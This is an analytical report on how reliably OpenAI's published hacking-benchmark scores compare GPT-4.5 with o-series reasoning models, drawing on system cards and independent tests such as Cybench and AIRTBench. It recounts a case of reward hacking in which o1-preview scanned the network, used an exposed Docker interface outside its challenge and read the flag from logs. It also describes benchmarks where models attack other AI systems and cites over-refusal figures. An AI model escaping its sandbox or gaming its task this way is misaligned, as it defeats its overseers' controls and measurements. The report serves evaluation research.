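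Reasoning training must require some minimum of pretraining, since a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Epoch AI also says that reasoning training relies on a strong pretrained model. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, many people in AI believe that earlier attempts at reasoning training failed because the base models were too weak. If they are right, part of o1's lead over GPT-4o came from pretraining that OpenAI had already done.

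## How exact the scores are and whether the models were tested alike

Luck is unlikely to explain why GPT-4.5 scored 2% on the professional tier and o3-mini scored 21%, but it could easily explain the gaps between the two models on the easier tiers. OpenAI also changed the testing conditions between releases. Most of the changes with a clear effect on scores favoured GPT-4.5, so the early reasoning models may have been further ahead than the published scores show.

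### What twelve attempts do to a score

The usual estimate of pass@k starts from n rollouts of a challenge, of which c succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of sets of k rollouts that contain no success. With 16 rollouts and k = 12, there are 1,820 sets. If one rollout succeeded, 455 of those sets exclude it, so the challenge counts as 0.75 solved. Two successes raise the figure to 0.95 and three to 0.99. The score for a tier is the average over its challenges.

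If OpenAI instead counted the most favourable 12 of the 16 rollouts, a tier's expected score would rise by at most about 11 points. This would help GPT-4.5 against o1 and o3-mini, whose cards describe only 12 attempts, so the published gap would be too small. On the professional tier, GPT-4.5 can't have gained more than the 2% it scored. If that tier has 50 challenges, GPT-4.5 made 800 attempts, and a single success would be enough to produce that score. One success gives 1.5% by the formula, which rounds to 2%, or exactly 2% if OpenAI counted the most favourable 12.

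Allowing twelve attempts magnifies small differences between weak models. If attempts are independent, a model with a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has an 11% chance of solving it at least once in twelve (1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11), while a model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 46% chance. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 35. Between strong models the gap shrinks, since chances of 20% and 40% per attempt become 93% and almost 100%.

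If every professional challenge were equally hard for a given model, GPT-4.5's score would correspond to a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt and o3-mini's to about 1.9%, a gap of less than two points. If each model instead solved certain challenges every time and the rest never, the gap would be 19 points however many attempts OpenAI allowed. The truth is probably in between, as it was for deep research with browsing on. Deep research scored 30% with a single attempt and 70% with twelve, but it would have scored more than 98% with twelve if the challenges had been equally hard for it.

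Reasoning models also use more inference compute for the same number of attempts, because they write more in each one. This widens the gap in favour of the o-series.

### Which gaps could be luck

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of challenges in each tier, so this calculation assumes 50 high-school, 25 collegiate and 50 professional challenges. That fits OpenAI's descriptions of a set of more than 100 challenges and a professional tier much larger than the collegiate one. The calculation also assumes that each challenge is either solved or unsolved, and is drawn at random from a large stock of similar challenges. The standard error of a gap between scores p and q on m challenges is then the square root of p(1−p)/m + q(1−q)/m. For the professional tier, the standard error is about 6 points, and the 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either side of the gap.

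| Tier | Assumed number of challenges | o3-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 | 95% range for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 50 | 8 points | −11 to 27 |
| Collegiate | 25 | 5 points | −16 to 26 |
| Professional | 50 | 19 points | 7 to 31 |

On the two easier tiers, zero is well inside the range. A five-point lead on 25 collegiate challenges is a difference of about one challenge. An eight-point lead on the high-school challenges could be due to luck even if there were 100 of them.

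The lead on professional challenges is better supported. These ranges are rough when a model solves very few challenges, but Fisher's exact test, which works for small counts, gives a similar result. Assuming GPT-4.5 solved 1 of 50 challenges and o3-mini solved 10, two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large only about 0.8% of the time.

o1's lead on the same tier is much less secure. Its 13% would be six or seven challenges of 50, and the corresponding probabilities are about 11% and 6%. The professional tier is the only one on which o1 beat GPT-4.5, so under this assumption the scores are weak evidence that o1 was better at any part of the test. With 100 professional challenges the probability would fall below 1%. Deep research and o3 led GPT-4.5 by 45 and 57 points on this tier, which is too much for luck at any likely size.

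The two models mostly faced the same challenges, but the calculation assumes separate sets. An unusually hard shared set lowers both scores, so the uncertainty about the gap is probably somewhat smaller than calculated. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the same effect in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Their error bars for individual models are wide, but the errors are highly correlated, so they trust the trend across models more than any one model's result. They estimate the uncertainty by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts.

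OpenAI's system cards give 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 but not for pass@12. OpenAI computes these intervals by repeatedly resampling a model's attempts at each challenge, but not the challenges themselves. In the deep research card, it explains that this method captures randomness across repeated attempts at the same problems but not variation in the problems' difficulty, and that the intervals can be too narrow when a pass rate is near 0% or 100%.

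GPT-4.5's professional score is such a case. If the model had a 5% chance per attempt on some challenge, it would fail all 16 rollouts 44% of the time. The resampling would then draw only failures and show no uncertainty, even though the model's real chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts was 46%.

### Three sets of scores for o1-preview

Larger errors can come from the way OpenAI ran the test. It published three sets of pass@12 scores for o1-preview within three months:

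| Test | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, near-final version | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| September 2024, final version | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |

Between the September results and the December card, the professional score more than doubled and the collegiate score rose by 25 points, which is more than o3-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 on any tier. OpenAI called the difference slight and attributed it to "updated evaluation methodology", but didn't explain what it had updated.

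The collegiate tier, or the way OpenAI ran it, probably changed between September and December. Up to September, GPT-4o, o1-mini and both versions of o1-preview all scored 0% on it. From December on, every model in the main comparison scored at least 13%. Better models can't be the whole explanation, because o1-preview scored 0% in the earlier tests and at least 13% in the later ones. Some of the challenges may have been practically impossible in the old setup.

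GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini all took the test after this change, so it doesn't directly bias the comparison between them. It does affect comparisons with GPT-4o, whose August 2024 scores predate it. If the new method would have raised GPT-4o's collegiate score by 10 points, most of the apparent gains on that tier, 16 points for GPT-4.5 and 13 for o1, came from the method rather than the models. GPT-4.5's 34-point gain on the high-school tier is more reliable, since o1-preview's score there rose by only 7 points. On the professional tier, raising GPT-4o's score by even two points would turn GPT-4.5's one-point gain into a loss and reduce o1's gain.

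Scores can differ a lot between versions of the same model. In the two September results, the near-final and final versions of o1-preview differed by 16 points on the high-school tier of the same test. OpenAI's published scores for o1 also come from a near-final version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon as saying that the company ran these safety tests on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) that followed instructions less well. Roon also said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

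If Roon is right, o1-preview's December scores are a better guide to the released o1 than o1's own scores. o1-preview trailed GPT-4.5 by 3 points on the high-school tier but led by 9 on the collegiate tier and 14 on the professional tier. With 50 professional challenges, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. OpenAI's final tests of GPT-4.5 used the launched model, so testing an early o1 would have made the published gap between o1 and GPT-4.5 too small. It may also explain GPT-4.5's apparent lead on the collegiate tier.

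### Repairs, round limits and the closest match

The o3-mini card reports that OpenAI changed fewer than 10% of the challenges between releases because some failed to start or had other bugs. OpenAI ran o3-mini on the repaired set but copied the scores for o1 and other earlier models from those models' cards. A challenge that won't start usually counts as a failure, so OpenAI acknowledges that the older scores may be too low. If the faults were spread evenly and o1 could have solved every broken challenge, its high-school score would have been up to 10 points higher, enough to overtake GPT-4.5. The repairs therefore probably narrowed the published gap between o1 and GPT-4.5, but did not affect the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini.

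The limit on tool use is less clear. The cards for o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini report a limit of 60 rounds per attempt, while those for deep research, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini don't mention one. OpenAI may have raised the limit or left it out of the description. If it raised the limit, GPT-4.5 had an advantage over o1 and o3-mini, and the published gap is again too small.

But extra rounds help only a model that is still making progress. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* attributes those models' high scores partly to their ability to use long rollouts, so a looser limit may have helped them much more than GPT-4.5. Other models stop long before any limit. When Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1 on METR's tasks, they found that the model had given up too early in 16 of them.

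GPT-4.5 and deep research were tested under the most similar conditions, since their cards describe the test in almost the same words. OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools of one deep research model to improve its results without browsing, but that was an internal version without the final safety training. The 47% on the professional tier is the released model's score. Of all the gaps, deep research's 45-point lead on that tier is therefore the least likely to come from a change in the test.

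### Whether the harness suited the model

Even identical conditions can favour one model, because a harness that suits one may not suit another. METR found this when it tested o1-preview on long tasks covering general autonomy. OpenAI reports in its September 2024 card that o1-preview had trouble using tools and responding to feedback in a basic harness, and did worse than publicly available models. METR then adapted the harness, for example by having the model generate several options at each step and select one. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

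METR had a similar experience with o1. In the basic harness, o1 did worse than a public model, but after some adaptation it matched people given two hours per task. METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.

OpenAI's biology tests contain a more extreme example. One task was to find the Ebola virus genome in a public archive. The released version of o1-preview never succeeded in a browsing harness built by the company Ranger, but succeeded every time in another setup. o3-mini did well in both, at 92% and 100%. When the task was to order DNA online, o1-mini succeeded every time with Ranger's harness and never without it. Each figure comes from about ten attempts at a single task, so the exact rates mean little, but neither setup was better for every model and task.

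*ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source harnesses on a larger test of 300 real software faults, all using GPT-4o, which isolates the effect of the harness. GPT-4o repaired 147 faults with the best harness and between 102 and 119 with the others, so its score ranged from 34% to 49%. This 15-point spread is larger than o1's lead over GPT-4.5 on the professional tier and somewhat smaller than o3-mini's.

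Together, the five harnesses repaired 184 different faults, and *ReCreate* treats the 37 that the best harness missed as recoverable through better design. Some of those 37 were probably repaired by luck, since five attempts with a single harness would also repair more faults than one.

The direction of this effect on OpenAI's hacking scores depends on its harness, which the cards describe only briefly. If the harness was as basic as METR's first one, it probably held back o1 and perhaps o3-mini, and the published gap is too small. But OpenAI had been testing reasoning models for months by February 2025. It used a simple harness written for o1 on a different set of tasks in the GPT-4.5 card, and METR ran quick tests of GPT-4.5 in a harness optimised for o1. If the hacking harness was also designed around o1, GPT-4.5 was at a disadvantage and the gap is too large.

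GPT-4.5 could evidently operate the harness, since it solved 53% of the high-school challenges in it. A poor fit between model and harness could still have hurt its results more on longer challenges, where small mistakes in handling tools accumulate. This is one of the few flaws that might explain a low score specifically on the professional tier. Testing GPT-4.5 in several harnesses would have shown whether it does. OpenAI says it tried custom harnesses and prompts "where relevant", but doesn't say whether it did so for the hacking test.

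### Refusals

A model that refuses to hack scores zero, however capable it is. The released GPT-4.5 refused harmless requests more often than o1 did. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, GPT-4.5 complied with 85% and o1 with 92%. On OpenAI's standard set of harmless requests, GPT-4.5 complied with 71% and o1 with 79%.

Refusals can drastically lower a model's score. On questions about planning a biological attack, a version of GPT-4.5 without the safety training scored up to 59%, depending on the stage of the attack, while the released version refused and scored 0% on every stage. If GPT-4.5 also refused some of the hacking challenges, the published gap is too large.

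Refusals are unlikely to explain most of the gap. If every professional challenge were equally hard and GPT-4.5 were exactly as capable as o3-mini, GPT-4.5 would have to refuse about eleven of its twelve attempts for its score to fall from 21% to 2%. It would also have to refuse that often on the professional challenges while attempting many of the high-school ones, which run on the same kind of machine and also require finding a flag.

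The safety training didn't lower GPT-4.5's scores on other tasks that involve running commands. The released version scored 40% on OpenAI's agentic tasks and 38% on software repair, while the version without safety training scored 25% and 35%. Those tasks don't look like attacks, so a count of refusals on the hacking challenges would be better evidence of whether safety training affected the hacking scores, but OpenAI didn't publish one.

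### Unintended shortcuts

OpenAI's test gives a model credit for finding the flag by any method. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that most of the solutions found by o1-preview and o1-mini were shortcuts that the contest organisers hadn't foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced Python technique for inspecting and manipulating a running program, but one of the models solved it with a simple technique that didn't appear in any public solution guide.

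OpenAI gave two reasons why both models did better on the professional tier than on the collegiate one: the professional tier had shortcuts, and it was larger and more varied. Size alone doesn't raise the expected percentage, though it does make a score of zero less likely. A model with a 3% chance of solving each challenge would solve none of 25 about 47% of the time, and none of 50 about 22% of the time. Shortcuts are a more convincing explanation. They could also be why o1 and o3-mini later scored as well on the professional tier as on the collegiate one, although OpenAI doesn't say how often those two models used them.

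In one case, a version of o1-preview without the final safety training got a flag by going outside the challenge. The machine it was supposed to attack had failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network and found that OpenAI had accidentally exposed the control interface of Docker, the software that ran the challenge machines. It used the interface to start a new copy of the broken machine with a command that printed the flag, then read the flag from the logs. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but classed it as reward hacking, reaching a goal in a way the task's designers didn't intend. OpenAI saw no reward hacking by o1 on its hacking tasks.

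OpenAI found that reasoning skill made reward hacking more common, so shortcuts probably widened the published gap. Whether they made it unfair depends on what the score is meant to measure. A real attacker would use an easy way in that the defender overlooked, so finding one is a useful offensive skill. But solving a professional challenge with a simple trick is poor evidence of professional-level knowledge. If many of the reasoning models' solutions were like this, their lead on the professional tier reflects persistence and ingenuity more than advanced exploitation.

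### Published solutions

Competitors often post step-by-step write-ups of their solutions to public challenges. OpenAI found that in many rollouts with browsing on, deep research came across crucial steps or complete flags in such write-ups. To measure the effect, OpenAI removed those rollouts and recalculated the score, using pass@1 because some challenges no longer had twelve valid rollouts.

| Tier | Deep research with browsing, pass@1 | After removing contaminated rollouts |
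|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The professional score was about two thirds higher with the contaminated rollouts than without them. After their removal, the results with and without browsing were within the margin of error, and OpenAI concluded that most of the benefit of browsing had come from finding answers. Removing rollouts could skew the score in a way that repeating them without the write-ups wouldn't, since deep research may have found write-ups more often for some challenges than for others. Still, the effect is large enough to justify comparing only scores without browsing.

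Even with the browser off, a model might have memorised the method for a challenge, or even the flag, if write-ups were in its training data. OpenAI says it's important to keep test questions and answers out of training data, but doesn't report checking for memorised solutions to these challenges.

Memorisation would most likely favour GPT-4.5. Larger pretrained models generally remember more of the rare facts in their training text, and GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, compared with 55% for o1. This is only indirect evidence that GPT-4.5 remembers more hacking solutions, but if it does, its scores are too high and the published gap is too small.

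Reasoning training could partly offset this advantage. A model that remembers only part of a write-up may be able to work out the rest by reasoning through the problem and testing its guesses on the machine. A long chain of thought would help with that, so o3-mini might get more use out of a weaker memory. On the professional tier, GPT-4.5 solved only about one challenge in fifty, so whatever it remembered helped it very little there.

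## What independent tests of the same models found

Several groups outside OpenAI have tested GPT-4.5 and some of the o-series models on other hacking tasks, using their own harnesses. Most of the reasoning models again beat GPT-4.5, but by a much smaller factor than on OpenAI's professional tier. On one test, GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o3-mini.

### The Princeton run of Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest public equivalent of OpenAI's professional tier. It contains 40 challenges from four professional CTF competitions and gives the time the first human team took to solve each one, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

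Researchers at Princeton University ran nine models on Cybench for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests models in a common harness. Such comparisons were rare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the project with nine benchmarks, and reports that earlier work had tested four or more of the chosen models with the same harness on only two of them. The later version leaves out cybersecurity, so the Cybench results stop at early 2025 and include neither o1 nor o3.

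The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Cybench* results page shows one attempt per task for each model discussed here. Of the 40 tasks, o3-mini solved 10 (25%), o1-preview 8 (20%), GPT-4.5 7 (17.5%), and GPT-4o and o1-mini 5 each (12.5%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without o-series-style reasoning training, solved 8, as many as o1-preview.

o3-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 is three tasks, or 7.5 percentage points. By the same calculation as for OpenAI's tiers, the 95% range for that lead runs from roughly −10 to +25 points. The range includes zero, but it also includes o3-mini's 19-point lead on OpenAI's professional tier, so the run is too small to show whether the two tests disagree.

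Both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison slightly more precise. In the best case for o3-mini, it solved all seven of the tasks GPT-4.5 solved and three more. If the models were equally capable, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either, and the same model would have solved all three such tasks a quarter of the time.

### The institutes' test of o1

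The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested a pre-release version of o1 in late 2024. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has no score for GPT-4.5, which came out later.

The American institute gave each model ten attempts at every Cybench task, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once, compared with 35% for both o1-preview and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 27.5% for GPT-4o. o1 solved every task that any of the others did, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them solved. It solved one of these in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in one.

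The ten-point lead over Claude could easily be luck, since each score has a standard error of about 8 points. The lead over GPT-4o is less likely to be luck, because o1 solved every task that GPT-4o solved, plus seven more. Two equally capable models would produce such a one-sided result only about 1.6% of the time.

o1 did less well on the British institute's 47 challenges. Security experts had written 32 of them privately, which makes it unlikely that any model had seen a solution. At the easiest level, o1 solved 79% and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90%. At the next level, meant for someone with one to three years of professional experience, Claude solved 46% and o1 solved 36%. (A list of findings early in the report gives o1 46% as well, but the detailed results and the institutes' web summary both give 36%.) The institutes treat these differences as within the margin of error.

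US AISI and UK AISI's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, concludes that o1 was largely on par with the reference models, except in cryptography, where it was more capable. The version they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but a version better suited to tools might have scored higher.

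### One benchmark, three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues also tested models on Cybench themselves. TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense* reproduces the scores from the Cybench leaderboard, rounded to whole percentages. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the exact scores are easy to recover from the rounded ones. The table lists the exact scores alongside the Princeton results and the American institute's average over ten attempts.

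| Model | Benchmark's own leaderboard | Princeton | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 17.5% | 17.5% | Not tested |
| o1-mini | 10% | 12.5% | Not tested |
| o1-preview | 10% | 20% | 25.8% |
| o1 | Not tested | Not tested | 34.5% |
| o3-mini | 22.5% | 25% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 17.5% | Not tested | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Not tested | 20% | 29.8% |

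o1-preview's score more than doubles from the first column to the last. On the benchmark's own leaderboard it trails both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, while at Princeton it is ahead of both. The American institute had also repaired faults in some of the challenges, and the three groups used different versions of GPT-4o, so the harness isn't the only difference between the columns. Still, a reader with only the first column would conclude that GPT-4.5 was clearly better at hacking than o1-preview.

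A second measure helps explain o1-preview's poor result there. Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and asked the models these one after another. o1-preview answered 46.8% of them correctly, the best result of the eight models they first tested, while GPT-4o answered 28.7%. Without the questions to guide it, o1-preview completed fewer whole tasks than GPT-4o. It could evidently work out many of the steps but often failed to complete a task on its own.

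The American institute's results also show why GPT-4.5 solved 17.5% of Cybench in one attempt but only 2% of OpenAI's professional challenges in twelve. On eleven Cybench tasks, the first human team to finish took 11 minutes or less. A model could score 17.5% by solving only these quick tasks, and they made up nine of the eleven tasks that GPT-4o solved. The three cryptography tasks that only o1 solved had taken human teams 36 to 65 minutes. If reasoning training helps mainly with longer tasks like these, its effect will look small on a test with many quick ones.

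Every model in the table failed most of the Cybench tasks, though the tasks are solvable. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, solved 94.1% of them.

### Planted flaws in a web server

Cybench's challenges are public, like OpenAI's, so a model may have memorised solutions. Zhang and colleagues found little overlap with training data for most of the models they first tested, but they tested those models before GPT-4.5 came out.

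*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2025) largely avoided the problem of models remembering published solutions. The benchmark, from the Alan Turing Institute, uses a copy of the Nginx web server in which the organisers of a US government competition had planted 14 flaws. The organisers published the flaws and their solutions only after the semifinals, and Ristea and Mavroudis judged that too recent for them to be in the models' training data. This matters most for GPT-4.5, the model most likely to remember old write-ups. It may still have known ordinary Nginx code better than the other models did, but it probably couldn't have memorised the answers.

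For each flaw, the model received the source files containing it, the code that would pass input to the server, and the type of error to trigger. It had to write an input that triggered that error. After a failure, the model saw the result, criticised its own attempt and tried again, up to 15 times in all. The task therefore tests careful reading of code more than the exploration and long series of commands that a CTF challenge requires.

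| Model | Reasoning training | Flaws triggered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Yes | 13 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 10 |
| o1 | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | No | 7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 1 |

The results table in *HonestCyberEval* has no row for o1, so its score of 9 comes from the 64.29% in the text. The paper's one real contradiction is in a chart caption, which gives o1-preview nearly 65% and several other models between 11.76% and 17.65%, far below their scores in the table. Those figures match 11, 2 and 3 out of 17, so the caption is probably left over from an earlier version that counted 17 flaws. The table is more reliable because it agrees with the text.

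Every reasoning model except o1-mini beat every model without reasoning training. With only 14 flaws, though, most of the gaps are weak evidence of a difference in ability. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable models would differ by at least as much as o3-mini and GPT-4.5 about 44% of the time, and by at least as much as o1-preview and GPT-4.5 about 3% of the time. The o1-preview result is stronger evidence, but its lead is the largest of several, and the largest is more likely to be partly due to chance.

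Most models used a tool that passed their input to the server. o1-preview couldn't call tools, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't combine tool calls with reasoning, so Ristea and Mavroudis took those models' inputs from ordinary messages. These two models scored 13 and 10. Ordinary messages may have suited them better, which would help explain why o1-preview beat its successor.

The reasoning models also used more inference compute. Ristea and Mavroudis set o1 and o3-mini to high reasoning effort, and o3-mini took about two and a half minutes to write an input, compared with 18 seconds for GPT-4o. Part of o3-mini's lead may come from that extra time, and the results don't show how it would have done with less.

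The competition's difficulty ratings were a poor guide to what the models could do. Of the nine rated flaws, GPT-4.5 triggered three of the four hard ones but only one of the three easy ones and neither of the two medium ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o showed the same pattern. It triggered five flaws in all, and GPT-4.5 triggered those five and two others. OpenAI's tiers also rest on a person's judgement, so they may be no better a guide.

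### Attacks on AI systems

GPT-4.5 is ahead on a less familiar benchmark, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), which has 70 CTF challenges where the target is an AI system. In 28 of them, the attacking model tries to talk a language model into revealing or doing something it shouldn't. Others involve fooling an image classifier or reconstructing a model's training data. The attacking model writes Python code in a notebook and has up to 100 steps.

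GPT-4.5 solved 34 challenges, o3-mini 33 and GPT-4o 24. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during the testing, so it had about five attempts per challenge while the others had ten, and it might have solved more with more attempts. The success rate per attempt adjusts for this difference, and it was 36.9% for GPT-4.5, 28.4% for o3-mini and 20.3% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 led o3-mini at every difficulty level, by 55.0% to 42.4% on easy challenges, 23.6% to 18.3% on medium ones and 2.0% to 0.0% on hard ones. Its skill with language doesn't explain the whole lead, because it also led in categories that involve little persuasion. In the five challenges that Dawson and colleagues class as system exploitation, the category closest to ordinary hacking, GPT-4.5 succeeded in 12% of attempts and o3-mini in none.

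This is still only modest evidence. GPT-4.5's lead per attempt has a 95% range of at most about −7 to +24 points if the 70 challenges are treated as a random sample. Almost all the challenges were public, and the models had internet access, so some successes may have come from published solutions. Many challenges also require knowledge of machine learning that has little to do with breaking into a server.

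Two features of the setup may have helped GPT-4.5. The harness didn't let a model stop trying before its 100 steps ran out, which would matter if GPT-4.5 tended to stop early in OpenAI's test. Dawson and colleagues also left o3-mini at its default medium reasoning effort, and it used only about a fifth more tokens than GPT-4.5. If that count includes o3-mini's hidden reasoning, the two models were much closer in inference compute than reasoning and non-reasoning models usually are. But o3-mini also ran at medium effort at Princeton, where it came first, and more effort doesn't reliably help. Kapoor and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons on benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

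### METR's test of GPT-4.5

METR tested GPT-4.5 on general autonomy and AI research tasks, which measure how well a model carries out long pieces of work on a computer but provide little evidence about hacking. According to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card, METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days and ran quick experiments in a harness optimised for o1. GPT-4.5 scored between GPT-4o and o1. METR estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes, meaning it could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person about that long.

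The harness may have limited GPT-4.5's performance. METR had seen some of OpenAI's internal results and compared its own findings with them, so the test was not a blind check.

In METR's tests, o1 also ranked above GPT-4.5, which suggests that its advantage isn't specific to hacking. This is another sign that OpenAI's test partly measures general competence as an agent.

### Comparison with OpenAI's professional tier

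| Test | Attempts per task | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | o3-mini's score divided by GPT-4.5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional tier | 12 (10 for GPT-4o) | 1% | 2% | 21% | About 10 |
| Cybench at Princeton | 1 | 12.5% | 17.5% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Planted flaws in Nginx | Up to 15 | 36% | 50% | 71% | 1.4 |
| Attacks on AI systems | 10 (about 5 for GPT-4.5) | 34% | 49% | 47% | 1.0 |

o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 in two of the three independent tests, by 10 tasks to 7 both times. In percentage points, its lead on the Nginx flaws is about as large as on OpenAI's professional tier. The ratio is much smaller, however, and in none of these tests did GPT-4.5 come close to failing altogether.

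Some of the difference must come from the tasks. On a very hard set, a modest advantage can mean a few successes instead of almost none, and the cryptography tasks that only o1 solved suggest that reasoning models have an advantage on longer problems. But OpenAI's harness or GPT-4.5's refusals could also have lowered GPT-4.5's professional score, and the independent tests can't rule that out. Nobody has published a direct check, which would be to run GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's professional challenges in another group's harness.

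GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in all three independent tests and in METR's. It led by only two tasks each on Cybench and the Nginx flaws, but by ten on the AI-security challenges, even though it had fewer attempts. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that GPT-4.5 was better at hacking than GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5's extra pretraining caused the improvement, the results also count against the claim that scale contributed nothing.

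The case for reasoning training is clearer on price than on scores. The Nginx test cost $327 with GPT-4.5 and about $8 with o3-mini, and the Princeton run cost $266 and about $6, using an assumed price for o3-mini. An attacker with a fixed budget could make around 40 attempts with o3-mini for each one with GPT-4.5. This is evidence about the cheapest way to get hacking skill in early 2025, not about where the skill comes from.

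o1-mini doesn't fit the popular reading at all. It had reasoning training, yet it only tied with GPT-4o at Princeton and triggered one Nginx flaw where GPT-4o triggered five. On a simple penetration-testing task in *AutoPenBench* (2024), GPT-4o succeeded in all five attempts and o1-mini in none. Trouble with the harnesses may explain some of this, but three separate groups got poor results from it.

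Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, had no o-series-style reasoning training but matched o1-preview in Princeton's tests and did at least as well as o1 on the British institute's challenges. Reasoning training alone therefore did not make a model good at these tasks, and a model without it could compete with some that had it.

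## How the models' training differed

Attributing the differences in scores to pretraining scale or reasoning training assumes that GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining than the o-series models, and that the models otherwise differed only in reasoning training. OpenAI has not published the training compute for any of them, but outside estimates make it likely that GPT-4.5 had several times as much pretraining as o1. However, OpenAI also changed other things, including what at least one of its small models learned during pretraining and how much practice the later models had with tools.

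### How much pretraining GPT-4.5 had

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from the model's benchmark scores, but hardware figures that Epoch published separately imply a much higher number.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each range spans the 10th to the 90th percentile. Epoch AI based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. The training run probably lasted from May to September 2024.

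Epoch AI used these figures to estimate cost, but they can also be used to estimate compute. Multiplying the low ends gives 86 million chip-hours and about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives 396 million chip-hours and about $1.2 billion. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs tend to achieve 30 to 40% of the maximum, according to Epoch AI. At 30%, the run used between 9 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle of that range, 2 × 10^26, is about ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, which is consistent with Karpathy's statement that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

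The estimate from benchmark scores is much lower. Epoch AI used models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then used each curve to estimate GPT-4.5's compute from its score, and took the median of these estimates. On models with known compute, the method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

| | From hardware (GPT-4.5) or an assumed range (GPT-4o) | From benchmark scores |
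|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | 9 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 divided by GPT-4o | About 9, from the middle of each range | 1.7 |

The hardware estimate is better for judging the hacking scores, because inferring compute from benchmark scores assumes that more compute brings better scores. A huge run with disappointing results would therefore look like a small one. Epoch AI doesn't seem to rely on the lower figure either. In a note on another model, it groups GPT-4.5 with xAI's Grok-3, whose training compute it estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

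The first version of OpenAI's system card described GPT-4.5 as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x", but this doesn't confirm the tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4. Efficiency is what a model achieves per unit of compute, so a run ten times as efficient as GPT-4's could have used a tenth of GPT-4's compute, the same amount, or far more. tmychow assumes that training becomes about four times as efficient each year, or about sixteen times over the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. On that assumption, better methods alone could account for OpenAI's "more than 10x", though OpenAI may have meant to describe the size of the run.

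More compute also doesn't bring proportionally more useful text. In a discussion summarised in *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, by the software company Weights & Biases, the model's developers said that data had replaced compute as the main limit on their best models. Detailed accounts of advanced exploits are a tiny part of the internet, so a run with ten times the compute may have included hardly any more of them.

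### The base models of the o-series

OpenAI hasn't said which base models it used for the o-series. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) state that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, but they don't say how they know. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o o1's "likely predecessor".

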